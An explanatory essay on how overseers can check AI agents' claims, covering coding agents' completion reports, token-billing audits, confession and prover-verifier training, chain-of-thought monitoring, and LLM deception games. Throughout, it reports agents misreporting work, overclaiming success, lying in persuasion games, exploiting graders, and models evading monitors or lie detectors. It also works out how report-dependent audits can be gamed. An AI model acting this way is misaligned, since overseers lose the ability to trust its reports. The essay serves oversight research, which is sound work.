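An *AI agent* is a language model that works through a task with tools, for instance by editing files and running commands, and then tells an overseer what it has done. The overseer can check some of its claims against traces left by the work, without trusting the agent. For other claims, the overseer has only the agent's word. Income on a tax return divides in a similar way, and Danish taxpayers were honest about the income that banks and employers reported for them but less honest about the rest.

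| Kind of claim | Check | Main cost | Likely errors | What the check leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact with a cited source | Open the source and compare | Reading time | The checker misreads the source, or the source is wrong | Contrary sources that the agent left out |
| Action recorded in a log | Compare the claim with the log | Little, if software does it | Missing entries, or a search that overlooks cases | Actions outside the log, and whether an action achieved its purpose |
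| Result that can be re-run | Run it again on a clean copy | Computing time | Unreliable or badly chosen tests | Whatever the tests do not cover |
| Forecast | Score it once the outcome is known | Waiting | Luck, especially with few forecasts | Forecasts that the agent chose not to make |
| The agent's own reasons or aims | Read its reasoning, or change the circumstances and see whether its behaviour changes | Many runs, and skilled interpretation | Several motives fit the same behaviour | Motives that make no difference in the cases tested |

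The last column matters most, because a check on what an agent said rarely covers what it left out. An agent that cites five studies in favour of a drug and ignores six against it will pass even if the overseer opens all five. The overseer would have to search for the other six himself, which may take about as much work as redoing the whole task.

In theory, a *proper scoring rule* encourages honest forecasts, because it pays the forecaster most, in expectation, for stating its true belief. One such rule deducts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an agent believes that its change has a 0.7 chance of making a web page faster. If it says 0.7, it expects to lose 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it says 0.9, it expects to lose 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Exaggerating adds only 0.04 to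 the expected loss, so the rule deters it only if the agent has almost nothing to gain from the decision that follows. The agent may well gain more than 0.04 if a forecast of 0.9 gets its plan approved and 0.7 does not.

### A coding agent's completion report

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout. The agent then reports, "All tests pass. I changed only these files. I found no other bugs."

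The claim about the files is the easiest to check. Version-control software keeps a copy of the project from before the agent started, and a command that lists every difference (a diff) takes seconds. The diff can also test the word "only", which claims that the agent changed nothing else, because it compares every file in the project. It doesn't cover changes elsewhere, such as a deleted database record or a setting on a remote server, or show whether the changes ended up in the right place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had uploaded its work to a new branch of the main project. The request it was supposed to update was linked to a branch in a contributor's own copy.

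A developer can check the claim "all tests pass" by re-running the tests. He should use a clean copy with the original tests, in case the agent has altered them, and count how many tests ran. The software company Explyt recounts a case from April 2026 in which an agent asked a testing program to run a test whose name matched nothing. The program ran no tests but returned the same code it uses for success, and the agent told its user that all tests had passed. The agent could not have learned from that code that no tests had run, so the maintainers repaired the tool.

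Even when tests really do pass, they may be weak evidence that the work is finished. In an example from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, an agent announced that all tests were passing and that the system was ready for release. The visible tests checked only that a function would load and that it could handle an empty input. A hidden test with a non-empty input failed. The diff showed that the agent had not changed the faulty file, so the true claim that it had modified no code was enough to show that its claim to have finished was false. Tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding problems for testing models, are broken.

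"I found no other bugs" is the hardest of the three claims to check. It is literally true even if the agent never looked. The developer can check part of it against the log, which shows what the agent opened and saw. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent misled the reader by claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap. The developer can also use the log to find problems that the agent knew about but left out of its report. *AgentSWE* (2026), which compares agents' final reports with the record of their work, found that one agent had recorded four tasks on which its final version did worse and mentioned none of them.

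Logs don't show which bugs the agent read past without noticing. To estimate how likely the agent was to miss a bug, the developer can plant some before the review starts. If he plants ten and the agent reports six, a real bug of similar difficulty had roughly a 40% chance of being missed. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted bugs resemble real ones, and planting them takes skilled work. The overclaiming study also used planted bugs, and agents that overclaimed were more likely to miss them than agents that had opened every file.

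The developer will probably also infer that the checkout now works, although that is not one of the three claims. Agents most often mislead by overstating success, which accounts for 235 of the claims (69%) in the study of unfaithful work reports. In one case, an agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests comparing the indexes passed and the agent declared all tasks complete, but for some kinds of table its code stopped before creating the indexes.

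Checking the logs of many agents by hand is slow, so overseers search them with software, often another language model, which introduces its own errors. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used such a search to look for cheating in its evaluations, it refined the search several times to reduce false alarms, and it still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

### When the sender keeps the log

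A log is good evidence only if the sender cannot rewrite it. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the *token*, a unit of text that may be a word or a piece of one, and only the company sees which tokens the model produced. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model wrote "Morocco" as one token, the company could report it as three and charge more for the same text.

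Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed an audit for this claim. The auditor needs access to the probabilities with which the model chooses each next token. From these he estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write a given text. Let E be the number of tokens on the bill minus this estimate. He starts with a score M of 1 and updates it after each answer:

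new M = old M × (1 + λE)

λ is a small number that sets how heavily each discrepancy counts. If the company is honest, E is zero on average and M does not tend to rise. The auditor accuses the company once M exceeds 20. If λ is small enough to keep M from going negative, the chance of M *ever* exceeding 20 for an honest company is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop whenever he likes without raising the risk of a false accusation.

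For one of the models tested, λ was 0.07. If the company added one token to every answer, M would grow by 7% with each answer and pass 20 after 45 answers. With three extra tokens per answer, M would pass 20 after 16. Real discrepancies vary from answer to answer, which slows the test. In simulations with three small models, the audit detected cheating companies after fewer than about 70 answers. It never flagged an honest company in 150 runs per model, each up to 100 answers long.

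Like sampling from a catalogue, this audit can detect habitual lying but not an isolated lie. It also works on old bills, so a company that becomes honest only when the audit starts can still be caught. But it tests only how the company split the text. Detecting whether the company ran a cheaper model than the one advertised, or charged for hidden reasoning that never took place, would require a different audit. The simulations also assumed that the auditor would be given the model's probabilities, which for a private model would probably require a legal duty to provide them.

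### What does an AI agent gain by lying, and what can it lose?

A company that pads its bills fits the deterrence condition well, because it earns money from each token it falsely bills and is still in business when the auditor reports. For an AI agent, it is less clear what the gain G and the loss L are, or whose they are.

The closest counterpart is reward in training. A developer has the model attempt many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model's resulting way of behaving is called its *policy*. Since most such algorithms push towards a higher average score, the assumption that the sender cares only about averages may be more accurate for a model in training than for taxpayers.

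Suppose the grader gives 1 to a report of success that it accepts, and 0 to both an honest admission of failure and a false report that it catches. Then L is zero, and only certain detection removes the incentive to lie. Any pass-or-fail scheme puts the agent in this position, which is also the job applicant's. If an honest account of partial work earns 0.5 instead, G and L are both 0.5 and the grader needs to catch half the lies. If the grader also deducts 1 point for a caught lie, L rises to 1.5 and a detection probability of 25% is enough. A developer can therefore reduce the checking needed by rewarding honest reports of bad news as well as by punishing lies.

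Some systems generate several answers and deliver the one that scores best. A checker who spots a false report among them can discard it, which protects the user but doesn't change the policy that wrote it, so the policy will keep writing similar reports. Much the same is true after release. A customer who catches a lie can reject the work, withdraw the agent's access to his files or switch to another model, but the policy changes only if the developer collects such cases and trains on them. By then, the developer may be training a successor model instead. An agent might still respond to a threat of losing access if its instructions mention one, but only because earlier training disposed it to do so.

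A penalty affects the policy that chose the lie only if the check comes before the reward, or if the result is used in later training of the same model. Otherwise the check acts as a filter, and the overseer should judge it by the false claims it removes, since it may not deter lying.

### Training models to give answers that are easy to check

Some developers have tried to train the sender so that a weak receiver can check its messages. The idea of a *prover-verifier game* dates from 2021, and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first found that a model trained only for correct answers got many problems right, but its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to judge each one made more mistakes and took longer.

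Their alternative trains two models, a prover and a verifier, in turn. The verifier is much smaller, in one case using a thousandth of the prover's computing power, and learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is randomly assigned a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it earns reward for convincing the verifier, but its solution must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions that fooled the last one.

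This is an attempt to turn cheap talk into hard evidence, in the terms used for human senders. If it succeeded completely, the verifier would accept every correct solution and no prover could write an incorrect one that passed. Kirchner and his co-authors prove that this outcome is equivalent to an equilibrium where the verifier moves first and the prover responds, so the receiver has commitment. Real models only approach this outcome. Over several rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to find a convincing error, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. But in a pilot study with some design flaws, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

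The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. This difference is known as the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid it by splitting the work between two models. The solver learns to find answers. The translator rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer even if it is wrong. A sneaky version of the translator receives the correct answer and writes a solution that supports a different one.

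| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained by a method like the 2024 one | 22.3% |

Kim and Lee used small, older models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They suggest that the single prover did badly partly because it had to write its proof without reasoning first. Both experiments needed training problems with known answers, which an overseer of open-ended work often lacks.

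The translator's text can establish that an answer is right, but it doesn't describe how the solver found that answer. This kind of check therefore doesn't test an agent's statements about its own reasons, which need another approach.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, the confession, which a system message requests after the model has given its main answer. The confession must list every instruction and objective the answer should have met, whether the answer met each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for reporting it. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare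 this to an anonymous tip line where culprits can collect the reward for turning themselves in.

The deterrence condition suggests why this could work with a poor grader. Suppose the reward for an honest confession is h. A model that cheated gets h if it admits this and at most h if it successfully denies it, so G is zero. If the grader catches a false denial with probability d and wrongly rejects a true admission with probability f, the expected reward is (1 − f)h for admitting and (1 − d)h for denying. Admitting is therefore better for the model whenever d exceeds f, even if the grader often makes both kinds of error.

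One of OpenAI's experiments fits this reasoning. The researchers deliberately used a weak grader to train both a model's main answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which got worse as judged by a stronger grader. Over the same training, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every violation.

The main test used a version of GPT-5 Thinking and tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. Averaged over these tasks, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model had misbehaved half the time, for example, that share would be 8.8%. OpenAI attributes almost all the unconfessed violations to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed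 its mistake.

Confessions are one of the few checks aimed directly at omissions, because they require the model to account for every objective, including awkward ones. The model can still leave an objective off the list, and it cannot confess what it doesn't know. OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. The scheme also depends on a commitment not to penalise confessions, which may be hard to keep. A developer who reads a confession will want to stop rewarding the cheating it reveals. If he does so by lowering the reward for that answer, the model loses reward by confessing, G is no longer zero, and he faces the same commitment problem as the brigands who promised to return the tribute.

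### Does a trained model have stable payoffs?

Economic models of lying assume a sender whose goal stays the same and who knows what she is doing. AI agents look like such senders in one respect, the direction of their errors. All nine unsupported final reports in *AgentSWE* claimed that the work was complete, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. If the errors were random, some reports should have understated the work done. An overseer can reasonably trust admissions of failure more than claims of success, as Grossman's buyer does.

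But one-sided errors need not be strategic. Training that rewards reports of success can produce a habit of reporting success, which persists even where it brings no reward. The agent whose testing program had run no tests was not lying, and no penalty would have made its report more accurate. Confessions raise a different difficulty. The same model that hides a shortcut in its main answer will admit it a moment later in another format, which a human sender who wanted the overseer to believe her would not do. The model's objective seems to depend on which output it is producing and how training rewarded that kind of output.

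It seems safer to treat the theory as an account of where training pushes a policy than as a description of what a finished model will do. From G and L, a developer can work out which reports his grading scheme encourages. He still has to measure how often a particular model misreports, and repeat the measurement after each round of training, because an updated model is in effect a new sender.

### How much can visible reasoning still prove?

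Many models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, and an overseer can read it for signs that the agent knows a claim is false. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than looking at actions and outputs alone. It is often the most direct evidence available for checking claims about an agent's reasons and aims.

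An agent's chain of thought is better evidence of lying than of honesty. Suppose that 10% of reports contain a deliberate falsehood, and that reading the reasoning exposes 80% of these without ever incriminating an honest report. If the overseer reads a chain of thought and finds nothing incriminating, the chance that the report contains a falsehood is still 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. If reading exposes only 40% of falsehoods, that chance is 0.06/0.96, or about 6%, which is a drop of less than half from the original 10%.

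AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties on which monitoring relies are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

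Models also have trouble controlling what their reasoning reveals. In earlier tests, OpenAI found them surprisingly bad at it, and worse after more post-training, the stage that follows the initial learning from text. AISI found recent models better at leaving out content they were told to omit, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this unprompted.

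OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models can do more without writing down their reasoning if they are better at predicting text or have certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect chains of thought to become less useful to overseers as models grow more capable.

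An overseer can therefore still act on an incriminating passage in the model's written reasoning, but should give less and less weight to the absence of one. Checks that compare a claim with something outside the model, such as a diff or a fresh test run, do not depend on that reasoning. Confessions may not depend on it either, since OpenAI's early results held up when the model gave its main answer without a chain of thought.

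## How do language-model agents act when some of their claims can be checked?

In 2026, several research groups had language models play games much like the ones economists study, with one model as the sender and another model or a program as the receiver. When the instructions reward persuasion, most of these models lie, and they tend to lie more about what the receiver cannot check. There is much less evidence that a moderate risk of being caught deters them.

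### What models say when nobody can check

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. Each prompt included the true value (a number between 0 and 1), the sender's bias b, the payoffs and a request for one short message. The main experiment used five biases, 200 values for each bias and three wordings: a neutral one, one that told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one that stressed accurate and honest communication. With later additions, the study covers 39,569 messages.

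The researchers scored how much the messages revealed about the value, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (a reader could always tell which twentieth of the range the value lay in). The averages below leave out Llama 3.3, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Sender's bias b | Information in the models' messages | Information in the best cheap-talk equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
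| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as theory predicts, but at b = 0.12 they still conveyed about 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. The models typically stated the true value plus their bias instead of giving an interval. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A third of the prompts stressed honesty, so nearly all the reports written under that instruction must have been inflated too.

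A human sender who expects the receiver to take her literally exaggerates in the same way. But the receiver in this benchmark was a statistical program that the researchers fitted to the messages afterwards. It corrected for the bias, so the exaggeration gained the sender nothing. The models could not adapt because they never received its responses.

Some models can be vague in the way the theory describes. When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the best equilibrium, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. The reasoning models may have known the standard formula from their training data. When the prompt gave a number of intervals that no equilibrium can have, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated the correct intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages, and the other models did so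 very rarely or never.

Vagueness would not have helped the sender here. At b = 0.12, its expected loss is 0.014 if it reveals everything to this receiver and 0.050 if it uses the equilibrium intervals. The benchmark therefore does not show what these models would do if vagueness helped them, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge.

They also report an error relevant to anyone who scores agents' messages with software. Their original program parsed the message "Interval 7" as the number 7. As a result, it gave GPT-5.5 an information score of only 0.17 at b = 0.01, even though the model had stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages. The corrected score was 0.54. The researchers found the error only by going back to the messages, because nothing in the original analysis revealed it.

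### A few checks among many claims

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game in which the receiver can check some of the sender's claims but not others. The sender might be a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. The sender knows 12 or 24 attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. The receiver has tools for checking only half of them, and some of the tools make errors. It can make two to four checks in the smaller games and three to eight in the larger ones, and it pays for each.

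The sender chooses which attributes to mention, loses a little reward for each claim and adds a short persuasive statement. It earns more when the receiver estimates some attributes accurately and others highly. If an error-free check contradicts any of its claims, it loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round, just as the wholesaler had its entire catalogue rejected over one proven lie.

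A rough calculation suggests that this penalty should deter many lies. Suppose an honest message is worth 0.6 to the sender and 12 attributes count equally. Raising the receiver's estimate of one attribute from 0 to 4 then adds at most 1/12, or about 0.08. By the deterrence condition, a 12% chance of detection is enough to make the lie unprofitable. A receiver who checks two of six checkable claims at random, with perfect tools, would catch the lie a third of the time. Lies about attributes that can only be checked with unreliable tools are safer for the sender, because only an error-free check triggers the penalty.

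Most models lied even about attributes that could be checked. Mahmud and colleagues call this *fabrication* and call inflating an uncheckable attribute *exaggeration*. In the smaller games, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5-mini exaggerated more than they fabricated. For GPT-5-mini, the weighted size of the falsehoods was 0.21 on uncheckable attributes and 0.04 on checkable ones. Gemini 3 Flash exaggerated more than it fabricated only in the larger games. GPT-4.1-mini neither fabricated nor exaggerated in either size of game, although it had the same instructions to be persuasive, and it left out about half of what it could have said.

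Heavy fabrication worked for Kimi in the smaller games, where it was the best sender. In the larger games, receivers caught Kimi more often, and Grok overtook it. According to Mahmud and colleagues, Grok fabricated about as much as Kimi, but receivers caught it far less often, which suggests that it chose its lies more carefully.

### Are good liars bad at catching lies?

Each of the five models played as sender and as receiver against all five models, including itself, for 90 rounds per pairing and game size. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders tend to be worse receivers. The ratings below summarise head-to-head results across both game sizes. The last two columns come from the smaller games.

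| Model | Rating as sender | Rating as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Spending on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.41 | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.38 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 1.45 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 1.66 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 1.03 |

The inverse pattern holds for the first four models, but GPT-4.1-mini came last in both roles. With it included, the two ratings are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation of about 0.1). Five models are also too few to establish a general rule.

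A receiver's payoff in this game is its accuracy minus what it spends on checks. The last two columns show that payoffs differed mainly because some receivers spent much more than others. Accuracy hardly varied, ranging from 0.83 to 0.86 in the smaller games and from 0.75 to 0.77 in the larger ones. Kimi was no more easily misled than GPT-5-mini, but it spent more on checks to reach equally good estimates.

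Mahmud and colleagues found similar evidence when they tried to improve Grok's play as a receiver. They gave it a suggested spending limit and statistics on which claims the most successful receivers had checked. In the larger games, its checking costs fell by 19% and its payoff rose by 6.5%, without any loss of accuracy. In the smaller games, its payoff rose by less than 1%.

Receivers also have to draw the right conclusion from a check. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), three large models reliably lowered their trust in a source when a check contradicted it, but were much less reliable at raising it when a check confirmed the source's claim. Their verdicts could depend on which round was checked, or on which letter stood for "honest" in the answer options. They also mostly failed to act on their verdicts. If a sender gains little by being honest and passing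 a check, it has less to lose by lying, so the receiver needs a higher detection probability to deter it.

### What happens to the part that stays unchecked

Mahmud and colleagues replayed MixTalk under two other sets of rules to isolate the effect of verification. In the cheap-talk version, the receiver had no tools for checking claims, and making a claim did not itself lower the sender's payoff. In the disclosure version, the receiver learned the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned.

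The sender fabricated and exaggerated much more when its claims could not be verified (cheap talk). Under full disclosure, fabrication largely disappeared, but the sender now mentioned only favourable attributes. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under full disclosure and least accurate under cheap talk.

This comparison used only one pair of models, Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver, so other pairs might behave differently. The cheap-talk version also changed two things at once. Because claims were free in that version, the sender had reason to make more of them, and some of the extra falsehoods may come from the larger number of claims.

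Grossman's buyer assumes the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, but the receivers in MixTalk were far more lenient. In the larger games, senders left out attributes that made up 50% to 77% of the total importance. As receivers, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini estimated the missing attributes at almost exactly their prior averages. Some leniency is reasonable in a game where each claim carries a deduction from the sender's payoff, since the sender may leave out a claim only because it would gain less than the deduction. But people in laboratory experiments also guess too high when a sender stays silent, even when there is no deduction for providing proof.

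Erlei and Meub (2026) studied a different kind of partial check in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. Their sellers are experts who diagnose a problem and treat it, as a mechanic does. A customer's problem is equally likely to be big or small. A treatment that costs the expert 6 solves either problem, and one that costs 2 solves only the small one. Under a rule called verifiability, the customer can see which treatment he received, so the expert cannot give the cheap one and charge for the expensive one. However, the customer still cannot tell which treatment he needed.

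With self-interested experts, theory predicts that this check is enough. Customers should trust only an expert who earns the same margin on both treatments, because that expert has no reason to choose the wrong one. Competition should force every expert to price that way. GPT-5.1 departed from this prediction in both roles. As an expert, it kept giving the cheap treatment to customers with big problems, whether it was told to maximise its own payoff or given no objective. As a customer, it looked at how low the prices were and ignored the margins.

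The check could also reduce total earnings. Over 16 rounds, experts with no stated objective and their customers together earned $234 without the check and $129 with it. When customers could recognise experts they had dealt with before, the combined earnings were $322 without the check and $242 with it. An instruction to care about fairness, or about the total payoff, eliminated most of the under-treatment with or without the check.

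### Did audits deter the trader from lying?

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested random audits more directly. GPT-4.1 played both a trader that proposed a trade and a risk manager that approved or rejected it. Only the trader knew the trade's purpose and risk. It could submit a short explanation with *typed claims*, which are entries in fixed fields that software can compare with the facts. The four fields covered the trader's intent, two risk limits and its confidence. The researchers varied the audit rate from 0 to 1, and an audit could check one to four claims.

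About half the trades came close to the limits but complied with them. The risk manager approved at most 9% of these trades without typed claims, but more than 96% at every audit rate with typed claims. Fewer than 1% of the trades it approved in this comparison broke the limits.

Part of the improvement follows from the rules of the experiment, which required the risk manager to reject borderline trades that came without typed claims. A trader that made no such claims was almost bound to fail. The experiment also did not test free-text explanations on their own, so it is hard to separate the value of a checkable format from that of the information in it. Even so, GPT-4.1 filled in the fields accurately enough for a cautious rule to rely on them.

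Bańka and Chudziak also conclude that the threat of audits kept the trader honest, but their numbers do not support that conclusion. In their model, the trader gains V if a non-compliant trade is approved and loses L if an audit exposes it. If we leave out the cost of writing explanations, their condition for honesty is the deterrence condition with V in place of G.

They varied V and L while keeping the audit rate at 0.3. The detection probability was therefore at most 0.3. The fifth column below assumes it was exactly 0.3, meaning that every audit of a lie succeeded.

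| Setting | V | L | Detection needed | Average gain from lying | Approved trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 67% | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| Heavy penalty | 1 | 4 | 20% | −0.5 | 0.0% |

A trader that maximised its average payoff would have lied in the first two settings, and would have gained a lot by lying in the second. Bad approvals were still rare. They were also below 1% when the risk manager never audited, so lying carried no risk.

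The failed audits do not show deterrence either. In the baseline, 20% of audits failed, and because the audits were random, about 20% of the unaudited proposals must have had similar faults. If those faults had been lies that got bad trades approved, far more than 0.2% of the approved trades would have broken the limits. Most of the failures must have been something else, such as a wrong entry for intent or a breach already visible in the trader's own claims.

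When each audit checked only one claim, no audit failed. Yet 26% of audits that checked all four claims failed, and each of those failures means at least one of the four claims was wrong. A single random check should therefore have failed at least 6.5% of the time, or about 20 times in the roughly 300 audits. Perhaps the faults appeared only when the software compared two claims with each other. Although the single checks caught nothing, only 0.6% of approved trades were bad, compared with about 1% when audits checked more claims. These results suggest that the trader seldom tried to cheat, more than they suggest that minimal checks strongly deterred it, as Bańka and Chudziak conclude.

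They write that the trader became more deceptive when temptation was high and there were no audits. But they give no figures for that combination, and the incentive tests they report all used an audit rate of 0.3.

### A penalty large enough to matter

A market experiment offers better evidence that penalties can change what models do. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o plays both sellers and buyers. A seller earns $4 on a good product described honestly, $1 on a poor product described honestly and $6 on a poor product sold as good. In one version, only customer ratings discourage cheating. In the other, a seller can also attach a warrant, an $8 deposit that it forfeits if a buyer successfully challenges its description.

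A seller caught cheating under a warrant loses $2, whereas an honest seller earns $4, so the loss from being caught (L) is $6. Cheating successfully earns the seller $2 more than honesty, which is the gain (G). The deterrence condition therefore requires buyers to challenge at least a quarter of false claims. Buyers have good reason to challenge them, because they learn the true quality after the purchase and a successful challenge costs $1 and pays $8.

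Warrants reduced counterfeit sales from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, even though total sales rose. Counterfeits fell from about 13% to 3% of all sales. Both sellers and buyers earned more. Fear of losing the deposit may not explain the whole effect, because warrants also help buyers judge which descriptions to believe, which makes honest selling more profitable.

Each version ran only five times, and the results varied widely. In later tests, Lei and colleagues put sellers under financial pressure and let them exchange messages. With ratings alone, counterfeit sales then averaged between 7.4 and 9.8 per run, fewer than with warrants in the first experiment, so changing the set-up had at least as large an effect as adding the penalty. Warrants reduced counterfeit sales to one or none per run under two kinds of pressure, but in a simulated price war sales averaged 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without.

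### Stated payoffs and trained habits

The payoffs in all these games are numbers in a prompt, so the games test whether an already trained model acts on incentives described to it. They don't test what a model would learn if those payoffs were rewards in training.

How a model acts on such a description depends heavily on the model and the wording. MixTalk's prompt for senders included the line "You must engage in persuasive communication to maximize your payoff", so their lies are weak evidence of what they would do unprompted. GPT-5.1 cheated its customers without any such instruction, but Erlei and Meub's prompts called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", which may have made the task look like a game to win. GPT-4.1-mini told no lies in MixTalk, and the larger GPT-4.1 seldom got a bad trade approved when nobody was auditing. A habit of accurate reporting would explain both results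 without any deterrence. Audit rules can nevertheless influence what models report, as *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found when the chance of an audit depended on the report.

Checks can have a more lasting effect if developers use them in training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training with a lie detector can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. The outcome depended on how accurate the detector was, how much the model explored during training and how closely training kept the model to its original behaviour.

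## How should a small audit budget be spread over an AI agent's claims?

An overseer with time for only a few audits has to decide which of an agent's claims to test. If the overseer starts with the claims that matter most, an agent that expects this may change what it says to steer the audits elsewhere. It can do so only if the audits are *report-dependent*, because the probability of a report-independent audit is the same whatever the agent says.

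The overseer also has to choose how to test a claim. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for supervising long-lived personal AI agents, ranks the available checks by how much detection each adds per unit of budget, and selects them in that order until the budget runs out. Suppose that comparing a claim with the log uses 1 unit and exposes half of all lies, a fresh test run uses 3 and exposes 80%, and an expert's review uses 6 and exposes 90%. If the log and the test run miss lies independently, together they miss 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of lies, which matches the expert's review but uses 4 units instead of 6. The design then assigns checks to claims at random, because an agent that could predict the checks would lie only in claims that weren't going to be checked. A random draw can still be report-dependent, because the overseer may make some claims more likely to be checked than others.

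### Asking a model what its answer depended on

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, by Zhang and colleagues, studies a model that answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. In the paper's running example, a manager must choose between two candidates for a job that requires punctuality. One arrives on time and has three years of experience, and the other arrives late and has five. The model predicts that the manager will hire the punctual candidate. It gives the job's requirements a rating of 0.9 and the candidates' race, gender and age a rating of 0.1.

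The overseer can test these ratings with a *counterfactual check*. He changes one part of the input (a factor), asks the question again and sees whether the answer changes. A factor's true influence is the chance that a randomly chosen replacement changes the answer. In the example, changing the race and gender makes no difference, so their influence is 0. Deleting the punctuality requirement changes the answer, so its influence is 1. Because the overseer changes one factor at a time, he can miss cases where either of two factors alone is enough to produce the answer.

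He estimates each influence from a few replacements, three per factor in this study, and scores the rating with the squared-error rule described earlier for forecasts, known as the *Brier score*. If the true influence is Δ, the model's rating is p and the overseer tries n replacements, an audit of that factor costs the model on average

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The second term is sampling noise, which the rating does not affect. If the overseer chooses which factors to audit without regard to the ratings, the model cannot influence the noise, and its best rating is Δ.

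### Why silence pays when audits follow the report

Now suppose the overseer can do only one audit and chooses factors in proportion to their ratings. The input has two factors, each with a true influence of 0.5. With three replacements, noise lowers the expected score for an audit by 0.5 × 0.5/3, or about 0.083. A model that honestly rates both factors at 0.5 therefore has an expected score of about −0.083.

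If the model rates both factors at zero, the overseer has no claimed influence to guide his audits. Under Zhang and colleagues' convention, he then audits nothing, and the model scores 0, the highest possible score. If he had picked a factor at random to audit, the same report would have lowered the model's score by 0.25 for its error and 0.083 for noise.

| Model's ratings | Score if audits follow the ratings | Score if audits are uniformly random |
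|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (true) | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.333 |

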